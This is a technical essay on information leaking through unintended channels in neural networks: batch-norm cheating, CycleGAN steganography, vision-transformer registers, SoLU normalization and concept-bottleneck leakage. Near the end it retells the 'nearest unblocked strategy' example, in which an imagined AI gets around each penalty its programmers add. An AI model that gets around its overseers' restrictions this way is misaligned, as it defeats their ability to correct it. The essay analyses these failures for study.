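In video models, batch normalization can pass information from later frames to earlier ones. Rivoir, Funke and Speidel (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Batch Normalization for End-to-End Video Learning*, studied models that use video of an operation to predict how soon the surgeon will use a particular instrument. The model should use only past frames, but if a training batch is one continuous clip, the batch mean also includes later frames, some of which may already show the instrument. Rivoir and colleagues call this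 "cheating". With image networks that don't use batch normalization, even simple models beat the previous best results on three surgical benchmarks, although using longer clips also contributed.

Contrastive learning is especially vulnerable because its task is to compare examples. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) presented MoCo, a method that learns from photographs without labels. MoCo randomly crops and recolours each photograph to make two versions. One network turns the first version into a vector called the query, and a second network turns the other into a vector called the key. The loss is low when a query resembles its own key more than it resembles the keys of other photographs, which come from earlier batches. This is meant to make the networks learn what the photographs show.

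In MoCo, eight processors each normalize their own 32 photographs. Without a precaution, a query and its matching key are both normalized with statistics from the same 32 photographs, while the other keys have statistics from other batches. The networks can therefore find the match by comparing traces of these statistics, which He, Fan and colleagues call a "signature", without recognizing anything in the picture. Accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9 percent, but the vectors soon became less useful for classifying objects.

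Their solution, called shuffling BN, changes which photographs each processor receives before it computes the keys, and restores the original order afterwards. A query and its key then get their statistics from different sets of photographs. The photographs on each processor still affect one another through the mean and standard deviation, but the network can no longer use these numbers to identify the matching key. Other methods use layer normalization or compute the statistics over all processors together.

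## Extra information stored in pixels and image patches

Networks can also store information in pixels or image patches that the designer meant for other content. The best-known example is a 2017 network that stored aerial photographs inside street maps.

### Photographs inside maps

CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, and doesn't need matching pairs to learn from. One generator, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two discriminators push the generators towards realistic results. F could satisfy its discriminator with a realistic map of the wrong town, so training adds a cycle-consistency loss:

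size of (G(F(x)) − x) + size of (F(G(y)) − y)

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. The loss is low when translating an image to the other type and back returns the original. It was meant to make F draw a road wherever the photograph has one.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. When it converted photographs to maps and back, the reconstructed photographs contained details that were not visible in the maps. In one example, the map showed a roof as plain grey, but G, the network that turns maps into photographs, precisely restored the pattern of black dots on the original roof. Increasing the map's local contrast revealed a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty.

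Many photographs share the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original photograph exactly. Suppose two photographs differ only in the brightness of one roof, which is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If F converts both photographs to the same map, G reconstructs the same roof for both, and its average error there is at least 0.3. If F gives the roof a value of 0.50 in one map and 0.51 in the other, G can multiply the difference by 60 and reduce the error to zero. The discriminator can easily miss a change of 0.01. Gradient descent adjusts F and G together, so it can strengthen both F's encoding of this signal and G's decoding of it.

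Maps also have plenty of room for the extra information. A 256×256-pixel map has 196,608 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. If each value can stay the same or move one level up or down, the map can carry about 39 kilobytes, enough for a decent compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

Chu and colleagues then added random noise to finished maps before passing them to G. Noise with an amplitude of only 3 levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photographs almost as much as stronger noise did. (In the roof example, G would turn noise of 0.01 into an error of 0.6.) Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly over a few pixels had little effect on it. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the map's fine detail and not in the visible roads and buildings.

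They also picked a photograph and used gradient descent to alter an unrelated map until G turned it into that photograph. Invisible changes were enough for almost any starting map, and the changes needed shrank during training, so G was becoming more sensitive to faint signals. Because this experiment tested only G, the researchers examined how F encodes information by separately adding a tree to a photograph at two different places and recording how each edit changed F's map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.

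*AI Finds A Way* (2026) goes a little far in describing CycleGAN as storing a blueprint of the photograph without learning the intended translation, since the maps looked realistic. But the hidden signal removes the guarantee that a map matches its photograph. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) gives a clear example in which CycleGAN had to turn video-game frames into pictures that label every object by colour. It coloured a car as building and tree, and still reconstructed the car perfectly.

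### Blocking the signal or giving it a path

The discriminator misses the signal, Bashkirova and colleagues suggest, because it never receives a real and a generated image of the same content. It has to learn what maps look like in general. They tried two remedies:

- The first adds faint noise to the translated image before the return trip. A stronger signal would survive the noise, but the discriminator could also detect it more easily.
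- The second gives an extra discriminator an original image and its reconstruction in random order, and trains it to guess which is which.

On a task that replaced one computer-rendered actor with another, the translation error fell from 32.5 to 22.2 with noise and to 23.6 with the extra discriminator. A measure of sensitivity to noise fell from 6.5 to 1.1 and 2.4, respectively. Every image in this task has exactly one correct counterpart, so faint signals seem to develop even when the translation doesn't have to lose any information. The extra discriminator didn't stop them completely, as the model still stored some road markings on the video-game frames.

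Later researchers blurred or compressed the intermediate image, or left the photograph's reconstruction out of the loss. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the extra information its own path. A small network marks the features that have no counterpart in the other kind of image, such as the place names on a map. The model leaves these features out of the translated image and passes them directly to the generator that translates the image back. It also adds noise to the translated image so that information can no longer be hidden there. Chu and colleagues had suggested a similar fix, adding a fourth colour channel to the map. Gated attention applies the same principle in language models by giving a head a direct way to output nothing.

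### Background patches that describe the whole picture

A vision transformer usually has a class token in addition to its image patches, and this token's final vector summarizes the image. Many applications, such as outlining objects, also use the patch vectors and rely on each one describing its own patch.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured the length, or norm, of the final patch vectors (tokens) in DINOv2, a model from Meta that learns from photographs without labels. Most norms were below 100, but 2.37 percent were above 150. These high-norm tokens lay mainly in uniform background, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. The survey of attention sinks by Su and colleagues treats them as the counterpart of the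 first token in language models.

Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict various things from a single token.

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
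| Object class, ImageNet (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

So a high-norm patch of plain background was usually enough to identify the type of car elsewhere in the picture. The gain on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, was small in this study, but Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found a larger one, from 50.0 to 68.3 percent, in their replication, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*

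Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. Little information is lost when a model overwrites a patch of plain background, because the neighbouring patches contain nearly the same thing. DINOv2's training includes a task that rewards the model for keeping local detail in each patch's token, but evidently this didn't prevent the reuse. Unlike the first token of a text, an image patch can attend to every other patch, so a high-norm patch can collect information about the whole image.

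### Register tokens

A linear model can find information that the network itself never uses, so these results don't show that DINOv2 relies on the reused patches. Darcet and colleagues then trained models with register tokens, extra tokens that start from a learned vector and contain no part of the image. The model discards them at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared in these models. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, though the researchers used four. The accuracy of a method that locates objects from DINOv2's features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 percent, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3 to 84.8 percent. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned images, object location accuracy fell from 38.8 to 37.1 percent.

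Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, achieved much the same without retraining. In one OpenCLIP model, they traced the high norms to a few neurons that are highly active at every high-norm position. Fewer than ten of these neurons are in the layer where the norms jump. When the researchers copied the neurons' peak activity to another patch and set their activity to zero everywhere else, the high norm moved to that patch. They could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart.

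Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20 percent, but moving their activity to an added blank token left it unchanged. The trained model therefore relies on having a high-norm token somewhere, but that token doesn't have to be an image patch. In DINOv2, the added token raised accuracy at locating objects from 32.2 to 53.8 percent, close to the 56.2 percent of a model trained with registers.

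Another experiment tested whether a high-norm patch loses its local content. CLIP, the OpenAI model that OpenCLIP imitates, often misclassifies an object when someone has written the name of a different object on it. On a set of such images, the text caused this error 50.5 percent of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with the text, the rate fell to 7.5 percent, about the same as when the text was covered with a plain colour (7.6 percent). This is stronger evidence than the linear models provide, because it shows that the text stopped affecting the output.

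### What registers leave in place

Registers make attention maps look clean, but a clean map over the patches can still reveal little about what a model's output depends on. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) examines where the class token gets its information in DINOv2's last layer. In the two smaller models it draws mostly on the patches, and in the two larger ones mostly on the registers. For one image in the largest model, the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the layer's full output, so the two were practically unrelated.

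The same study helps settle a disagreement about whether high-norm tokens contain anything specific to the image. Another group had argued that they don't, because their vectors are almost identical across images. Lappe and Giese also found nearly identical vectors for the registers in the largest model, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. But a few very large coordinates produce nearly all of this similarity, and layer normalization shrinks them before attention uses the vector. Later layers can still read the part that varies between images, even though it makes up only about 0.1 percent of the vector's squared length if the large part is constant and the rest varies independently.

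Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are only a symptom. They measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lies on the main object. The figure was 42.7 percent for a vision transformer and 41.5 percent after adding registers. It was 68.4 percent for a convolutional network, where they used the average of all patches in place of the class token. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, has no high-norm tokens and still scored only 45.3 percent, so background patches can resemble the summary of the whole image without having unusually high norms. Similarity to the class token is an indirect measure of what a patch stores, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that registers solve the whole problem.

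Shi and colleagues restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model, which raised the score from 50.1 to 59.8 percent but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. Their preferred remedy builds the image summary only from selected patches, using a filter meant to favour the main object. It raised the first transformer's score from 42.7 to 55.1 percent, and the high norms disappeared.

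The pattern also varies between models. Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm patches in several small models, so size alone doesn't explain them. In Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to windows, these patches preserved their pixels slightly better than ordinary ones. In PVT, which lowers the resolution from stage to stage, their position could be predicted from them perfectly, which would happen if they always occurred in the same place. The replication doesn't establish the underlying cause. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, conclude that high-norm patches carry mostly texture. But they studied the smallest DINOv2 model, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers, so their result is weak evidence about the large models.

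Registers have nonetheless become a normal component. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default, and *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's successor to DINOv2, also uses them. According to *DINOv3*, a change to the attention mechanism still left some high-norm patches, while a gate on the value vectors removed the clear outliers but raised the norms in general. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) deliberately uses registers, which were introduced to fix an unwanted side channel, to carry information from one input image to another.

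### Picture content in the noise inputs

StyleGAN2 is a smaller example in which the network's parameters stay fixed. Karras and colleagues tested whether the generator can reproduce a given photograph by optimizing its inputs for 1,000 steps. These inputs are the style vector w, which has 512 numbers, and the noise maps, which have about 2.8 million numbers for a 1024×1024 picture.

After each optimization step, the researchers reset every noise map to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the values random noise should have. The optimizer still wrote recognizable image content into the maps, because mean and variance don't depend on how the values are arranged. For example, a map with +1 throughout its left half and −1 throughout its right half has exactly this mean and variance.

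They therefore added a penalty that multiplies each value by its neighbour, averages the products over the map and squares the result, once for horizontal and once for vertical neighbours. In random noise, the products nearly cancel, so their average over a map of 256×256 values is typically around 0.004. The half-and-half map has a horizontal average of 0.98.

The penalty also applies to smaller copies of each map. Each halving in size averages 2×2 blocks of values and doubles the result, which keeps the variance of pure noise at 1 but doubles the strength of any broad pattern. A pattern a tenth as strong as the noise would be hard to detect at full size, but after five halvings, from 256×256 to 8×8, it is about three times as strong as the noise. With the penalty in place, the picture content disappeared from the noise maps.

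### Room, reward and a coarse check

| Case | Spare room | What lowers the loss | Check that missed the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Fine detail in a map | An exact copy of the photograph after the return trip | A discriminator that learns only what maps generally look like |
| Vision transformers | Patches that resemble their neighbours | A good summary of the whole image | Accuracy on whole-image tasks |
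| StyleGAN2 | Millions of noise values | A close match to the target photograph | Mean and variance |

The remedies change different columns of this table. Adding noise in CycleGAN makes the spare room unreliable, and the penalty in StyleGAN2 makes the check finer. Dropping the requirement to reconstruct the photograph from the map removes the reward for hiding information, but also the pressure for the map to match the photograph. Registers give the network a more convenient place to store global information, but the background patches remain just as redundant, which may be why Shi and colleagues still found the closest match to the image summary in the background.

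## Leakage through layers designed to be readable

Unintended information can also pass through layers designed for people to read. Anthropic built its SoLU language models in 2022 to give each neuron a single meaning, but a normalization layer probably let other information through. Concept bottleneck models assign each unit a named concept before training, but the unit's exact value can encode much more than that concept.

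### One feature per neuron

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in an image network responded to cat faces, paws and the fronts of cars. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so most features use a pattern spread over several neurons. These patterns share neurons but rarely interfere with each other, because only a few features are present at once.

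Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage such patterns by changing the activation function in the feed-forward blocks to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax covers all the neurons in the layer, so one very active neuron reduces the output of the others. A feature spread over many neurons shrinks even when it occurs alone, because its neurons split the softmax weight.

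SoLU alone made neurons look much easier to interpret, but models using it predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. With layer normalization added directly after SoLU, models of every size up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within about 5 percent of their size.

### What the normalization scales back up

Elhage and colleagues added the normalization to keep activations at a workable scale. They later believed that it also lets through features spread across several neurons. Suppose that in a layer with eight neurons, one feature sets a single neuron to 4 and another sets four neurons to 2 each. Both patterns start with the same length.

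| | One neuron at 4 | Four neurons at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length before SoLU | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Active neurons after SoLU | 3.5 | 0.44 each |
| Length after SoLU | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Active neurons after normalization | 2.65 | 1.00 each |
| Silent neurons after normalization | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| Length after normalization | 2.83 | 2.83 |

SoLU shrinks the spread-out feature to a quarter of the other's length, and normalization makes them equal again. In general,

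LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

where LN is layer normalization. The softmax denominator is the same for every neuron, so normalization cancels it. It has no effect on the rest of the model, although it does change the activations that an inspector looks at. Normalization thus undoes a suppression that the designers wanted.

Some competition between neurons remains, because the exponential still favours the largest values within a vector. If the two features in the example occur together on different neurons, the spread-out feature is only 0.21 above the silent neurons, compared with 2.00 when it occurs alone. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that the models have two tiers of features. Features with their own neuron dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when those features are absent.

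The researchers interpreted neurons before normalization, where a value of 0.44 looks negligible next to 3.5. To see what they were missing, one of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words after normalization than before it. The comparison wasn't blind, because he knew which examples were which.

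This shows that small, mixed signals exist and that the normalization enlarges them, but it doesn't show that the model needs them. The recovery in performance suggests that it does, but the normalization may also have helped by making training easier, which was the researchers' original aim. Deleting only the weak activations and measuring the loss would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

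### What the raters could interpret

Three of the researchers judged 600 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at about 20 text passages that activated it strongly. They counted the neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 percent. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent. With 60 neurons per model, this 9-point gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU versions, so part of the benefit may not come from SoLU.

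The measure would also miss such a leak, because raters looked at strong activations and SoLU pushes spread-out features into weak ones. After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations.

### The 2026 case for ordinary neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Cammarata wrote for the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that a special activation function would be unnecessary if most neurons in ordinary models were already understandable. His preliminary audits covered Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

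Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons that start with one meaning and expand to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". He also added later architectural improvements to InceptionV1, the image network that provided much of the early evidence for superposition, and retrained it. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99 percent were in the retrained version.

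The 90 percent isn't directly comparable with the 35 percent that Anthropic's raters found in ordinary models in 2022, because the models, the tools, the unit of counting and the standard for what counts as one job all differ. Cammarata himself helped produce a 2023 estimate at OpenAI that only about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable, and such a wide range reflects the methods as much as the networks.

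In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron can therefore look polysemantic when judged by its inputs but appear to have a single meaning when judged by its output.

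Other studies measured how many neurons a model needs at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few features from a long learned list. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper to the essay, ran a test close to the one missing from the SoLU study. They kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. Their model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the loss by 2.9 percent.

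inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same allowance of 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger model has so many more neurons. An inspector who wants to follow a single prediction therefore has more to read in a larger model, even if each neuron is clear.

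For a model with a loss of 2, a 2.9 percent increase is about 0.06. In the SoLU models, a change of 0.01 in loss corresponded to about 5 percent of model size, so an increase of 0.06 would be like using a model about a quarter smaller. The conversion is surely different for a 2026 model, and deleting activations after training tends to overstate how much a network needs them. Even so, ordinary models seem to rely noticeably on their weak activations.

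Weak activations may be less of a problem in models with ordinary activation functions than in SoLU models. Cammarata finds that a neuron's weak activations are mostly on related material, such as general stories of sea voyages for a neuron that detects the *Titanic*. SoLU, unlike an ordinary activation function, gives a network a reason to move unrelated features into weak activations. The 90 percent figure still needs an independent check, which inneratom-ai plans to attempt next.

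### How a concept score leaks

In concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020, people choose in advance what certain units mean. One part of the network first predicts a list of named concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a second part, the head, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A person can see which concepts led to the answer and correct any that are wrong. Researchers often test these models on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, usually with 112 concepts.

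The original design trains the two parts together on a weighted sum of a concept loss and a target loss. In a soft model, the head receives the predicted probability that each concept is present, while in a hard model it receives only a yes or no for each concept.

Suppose a soft model must distinguish two equally common species that both have black wings. The correct label for "black wings" is yes for every bird, so it can't help tell the species apart. If the network gives the first species a score of 0.90 and the second a score of 0.99, an inspector reads both as yes, and the measured concept accuracy is perfect. But the head can subtract 0.945 from the score and multiply by 100 to get −4.5 or 4.5, which is enough to give the correct species a probability of 98.9 percent.

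This leak lowers the total loss. Using 0.90 instead of 0.99 for half of the birds raises the average concept loss by 0.05, while identifying the species lowers the target loss by 0.68 compared with guessing. Training therefore favours the leak unless the concept loss has about 14 times the weight of the target loss. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) chose among weights from 0.1 to 1.

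The leak can also cause a wrong prediction when a user correctly confirms a concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual way to set a concept to yes by hand. A score of exactly 1 would require an infinite value inside the network, so the method uses the 95th percentile of the values from training. In the example, that value belongs to the second species, so a user who confirms that a bird of the first species has black wings changes the prediction to the second.

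Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the concept loss, which rewards a score for containing the concept but never penalizes it for containing anything else. In principle, a unit could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the loss.

### Defining leakage

Mutual information, I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses it to define two kinds of leakage. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ the network's representation of that concept, and Y the correct answer.

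- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), for another concept j

With the two black-winged species, the label carries 0 bits about the species and the score carries 1 bit, so the task leakage is 1 bit.

Real concepts are correlated, so a measure of leakage should subtract the information their labels already share. Suppose that half of all birds have a black crown, half have a black throat, and 90 percent have either both or neither. An accurate crown label then carries 0.53 bits about the throat, and this isn't leakage. A crown score that revealed the throat label with certainty would carry 1 bit, so the leakage would be 0.47 bits.

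These quantities are hard to measure because scores are continuous and some models use a whole vector for each concept. The definitions also leave out a problem that Espinosa Zarlenga notes from earlier work. A network can predict a concept accurately from features that have nothing to do with it. If birds of one species nearly always have the same wing colour, the network could recognize the species from the head and predict the usual wing colour. The score would contain no extra information, but it would not be based on the wings in the picture.

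### Retraining on shuffled concepts

Park tested for leakage in November 2026 by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining, so a photograph of an apple might get the concepts of a truck. The labels keep their overall frequencies and combinations but no longer carry information about the image or its class. A model that depends on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance.

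The test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 892 concepts that a language model had proposed and OpenAI's CLIP had labelled.

| Model | What the head receives | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes or no | 1.0% |
| Latent class (Park's design) | Yes or no | 1.0% |
| Stochastic | Yes or no, with learned correlations | 5.0% |
| Label-free | Continuous activations | 65.3% |
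| Chance | – | 1.0% |

The label-free model learns its concepts by matching CLIP's similarity scores. It was as accurate with shuffled scores as with the real ones, which gave 64.8 percent in a separate run. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that the named concepts matter.

The number of concepts helps explain this. Each activation in the label-free model is a weighted sum of features from a large, fixed image network. Someone who knows a + b and a − b can work out both a and b. Similarly, enough different sums, even with random weights, preserve everything in the original features, so a linear head can classify the image almost as if the concept layer weren't there. The head also receives standardized activations, so a concept that hardly varies from image to image is scaled up to vary as much as any other, much as SoLU's normalization scales up weak features.

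Random yes-or-no concepts can preserve the classes too. If 20 questions each split 100 classes at random, the chance that at least two classes share all 20 answers is below half a percent. A hard model could learn these meaningless questions if every image of a class had the same answers. It would still pass the shuffling test, because shuffling breaks the link between image and answer. So although the test can detect a layer that works without its labels, passing it doesn't show that the labels mean what their names suggest.

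Correcting the concepts of a normally trained model gives further evidence. Park set concepts to their true values in random order on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes and 143 concepts. After 50 corrections, the hard model's accuracy had risen from 86.8 to 89.3 percent, while the label-free model's had fallen from 86.7 to 77.8 percent. A correction in the label-free model replaces an activation with the average for that concept, which erases any other information in the activation. The drop in accuracy is what one would expect if the model had depended on that other information.

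### What it costs to close the leak

If the head receives only a yes or no for each concept, it can't distinguish 0.90 from 0.99. Park's hard models lost little accuracy compared with soft ones when all their concepts were available.

| Dataset | Soft | Hard | Latent class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 67.5% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 38.0% | 40.0% |

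The latent class model also passes only yes or no to the head, but it treats concepts as related. It estimates which of up to 200 typical combinations of concepts an image shows, such as black wings with a black body. When a user corrects one concept, combinations that fit the correction become more likely, and the model updates the other concepts to match. On CUB, five corrections raised accuracy to 96.9 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for the ordinary hard model. Some of the advantage of soft scores may therefore come from relations between concepts, which a model can represent without leakage.

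Leakage is still possible with binary values, however. Seven of them are enough to give each of 100 classes its own code, and these models have 892. The concept loss discourages such a code by penalizing every wrong answer. The stochastic model's accuracy after shuffling was 5 percent, five times chance, which suggests that some information can still get through.

Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous scores but penalize information that the concept label doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the network's internal value and a fixed target, +3 for yes and −3 for no. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the example with two species, scores of 0.90 and 0.99 correspond to internal values of 2.2 and 4.6, and the penalty pulls both towards 3. If the two values still differ by 0.1, the noisy value carries only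 about 0.002 bits of information about the species.

Small leaks can still add up. If 892 concepts each leaked 0.002 bits independently, the total could approach 2 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify one of 100 classes. Designers must also balance the strength of the penalty against accuracy. A perfectly effective penalty would limit accuracy as binary concepts do, because the head would receive only the concept labels.

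### Leakage as a feature

The limit on accuracy becomes severe when the list of concepts is incomplete. If no listed concept separates two species, a model without leakage can only guess between them. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. On this view, some leakage is necessary, and what matters is whether the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts.

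He calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out about the answer, and if each concept keeps its own identifiable component, which a correction can change without destroying the rest. To encourage this, he adds a loss term that measures the error on the answer after setting every concept to its true value. The head then has to learn to use corrected concepts together with the leaked information. In one model, the extra term lengthened training by about 10 percent.

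The main experiment used CUB with only 22 concepts. A model with minimal leakage, whose head was trained separately on true concept labels, identified 47.6 percent of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed units added to the 22 concepts identified 73.3 percent. It predicted the concepts about as well as the first model, and its accuracy rose as the experimenter corrected more of them. Without the extra loss term, a hybrid of this size hardly responded to corrections. Leakage can therefore do the harm that critics describe, but training with that term can prevent it.

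Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each head used for each species. On average, the hybrid and the model with minimal leakage shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two copies of the minimal-leakage model trained with different random seeds (4.5). Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0. He asks why we should call the minimal-leakage model interpretable but not the hybrid.

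One answer is that the five largest weights can be a small part of the total. If five concepts have weights of 2 and 500 unnamed units have weights of 0.1, and every unit has a value of 1, the concepts contribute 10 to the score and the unnamed units contribute 50. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the other model was with all 22 concepts correct, so the unnamed units must have supplied information that decided many cases.

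Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, no model can fully explain its predictions, and that a partial explanation is still useful. I think this conflates why a bird belongs to its species, which the 22 concepts can't fully explain, with why the model gave its answer. If a model uses only those concepts, they explain its answer, even when the answer is wrong. An inspector loses that explanation once unnamed units also contribute.

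The leaky model is clearly better for a birdwatcher who wants an accurate answer and a way to correct it, but not for someone checking that a medical model ignores, say, which hospital took an X-ray. The unnamed units could encode the hospital. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern and doesn't try to rebut it, but regards them as a general problem of neural networks. Swapping the values of the 500 unnamed units between two photographs while holding their concepts fixed would show how often those units determine the answer.

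## Which structural limits hold against training

Many of the limits described so far let information through, but training does not get around every structural limit that reduces performance. Some limits hold for every possible setting of the parameters. Others hold in practice even though some parameter settings would bypass them.

### The strong claim and an older relative

The strong claim resembles an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, explains it with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalize that, it switches to cocaine, and after several more patches it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin. Each time, the AI moves to the best option still open, which is usually very similar to the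 one just blocked.

Arbital predicts this pattern only when the AI is searching for anything that meets its criterion, there are too many options for anyone to list, and the programmers can't specify exactly what they value. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a rule against playing in the centre leaves no workaround, because a person can check every other square and confirm that none has the same effect.

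Gradient descent is also a search, and it sometimes produces a similar pattern. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, massive activations nearly vanished, but attention sinks still formed in another way. However, gradient descent takes small steps from the current parameters rather than comparing whole strategies and picking the best one left. An architecture can also rule an option out, whereas a penalty only makes it score worse. If none of a network's operations can carry a piece of information to a certain place, training can't get it there, whatever the reward.

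In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed with the argument but thought that sensible designers wouldn't try to maximize a goal and patch it with penalties. Gated attention roughly applies this advice to architecture, because it makes most attention sinks unnecessary instead of forbidding them.

A more accurate version of the strong claim has three conditions. Training makes a network use excluded information when

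1. the architecture contains a path for the information,
2. using the path lowers the loss, and
3. gradient descent can reach that use by small steps.

### Limits with no path around them

Pfrommer and colleagues proved that a convolutional network without normalization can't tell the central positions of a noise sequence apart. The proof has three steps:

1. Each layer applies the same filters everywhere. The output at a central position is therefore some function of the numbers in the window around it, and the function is the same for all central positions.
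2. The inputs are independent random numbers from one bell curve, so all these windows have the same distribution.
3. The outputs therefore have the same distribution too, and the same average, so nothing in them distinguishes one central position from another.

In the 600-number sequences, this covers positions 65 to 535. The argument holds for any weights, so longer training or a better optimizer can't help.

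The argument is also narrow. Its first step fails if a normalization layer takes a mean over the whole sequence, and its second fails for most real data. In photographs, for example, the sky is usually at the top, so a network can guess where a patch of sky belongs from its content.

A causal mask in a language model similarly guarantees that a token's vector never depends on later tokens. The mask sets the token's attention scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, and softmax turns these into weights of exactly zero. After the first layer, the vector for the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens. Each later layer combines only the vectors for those five tokens, so the same is true after the last layer. The normalization and feed-forward blocks preserve this guarantee as long as they process each token separately.

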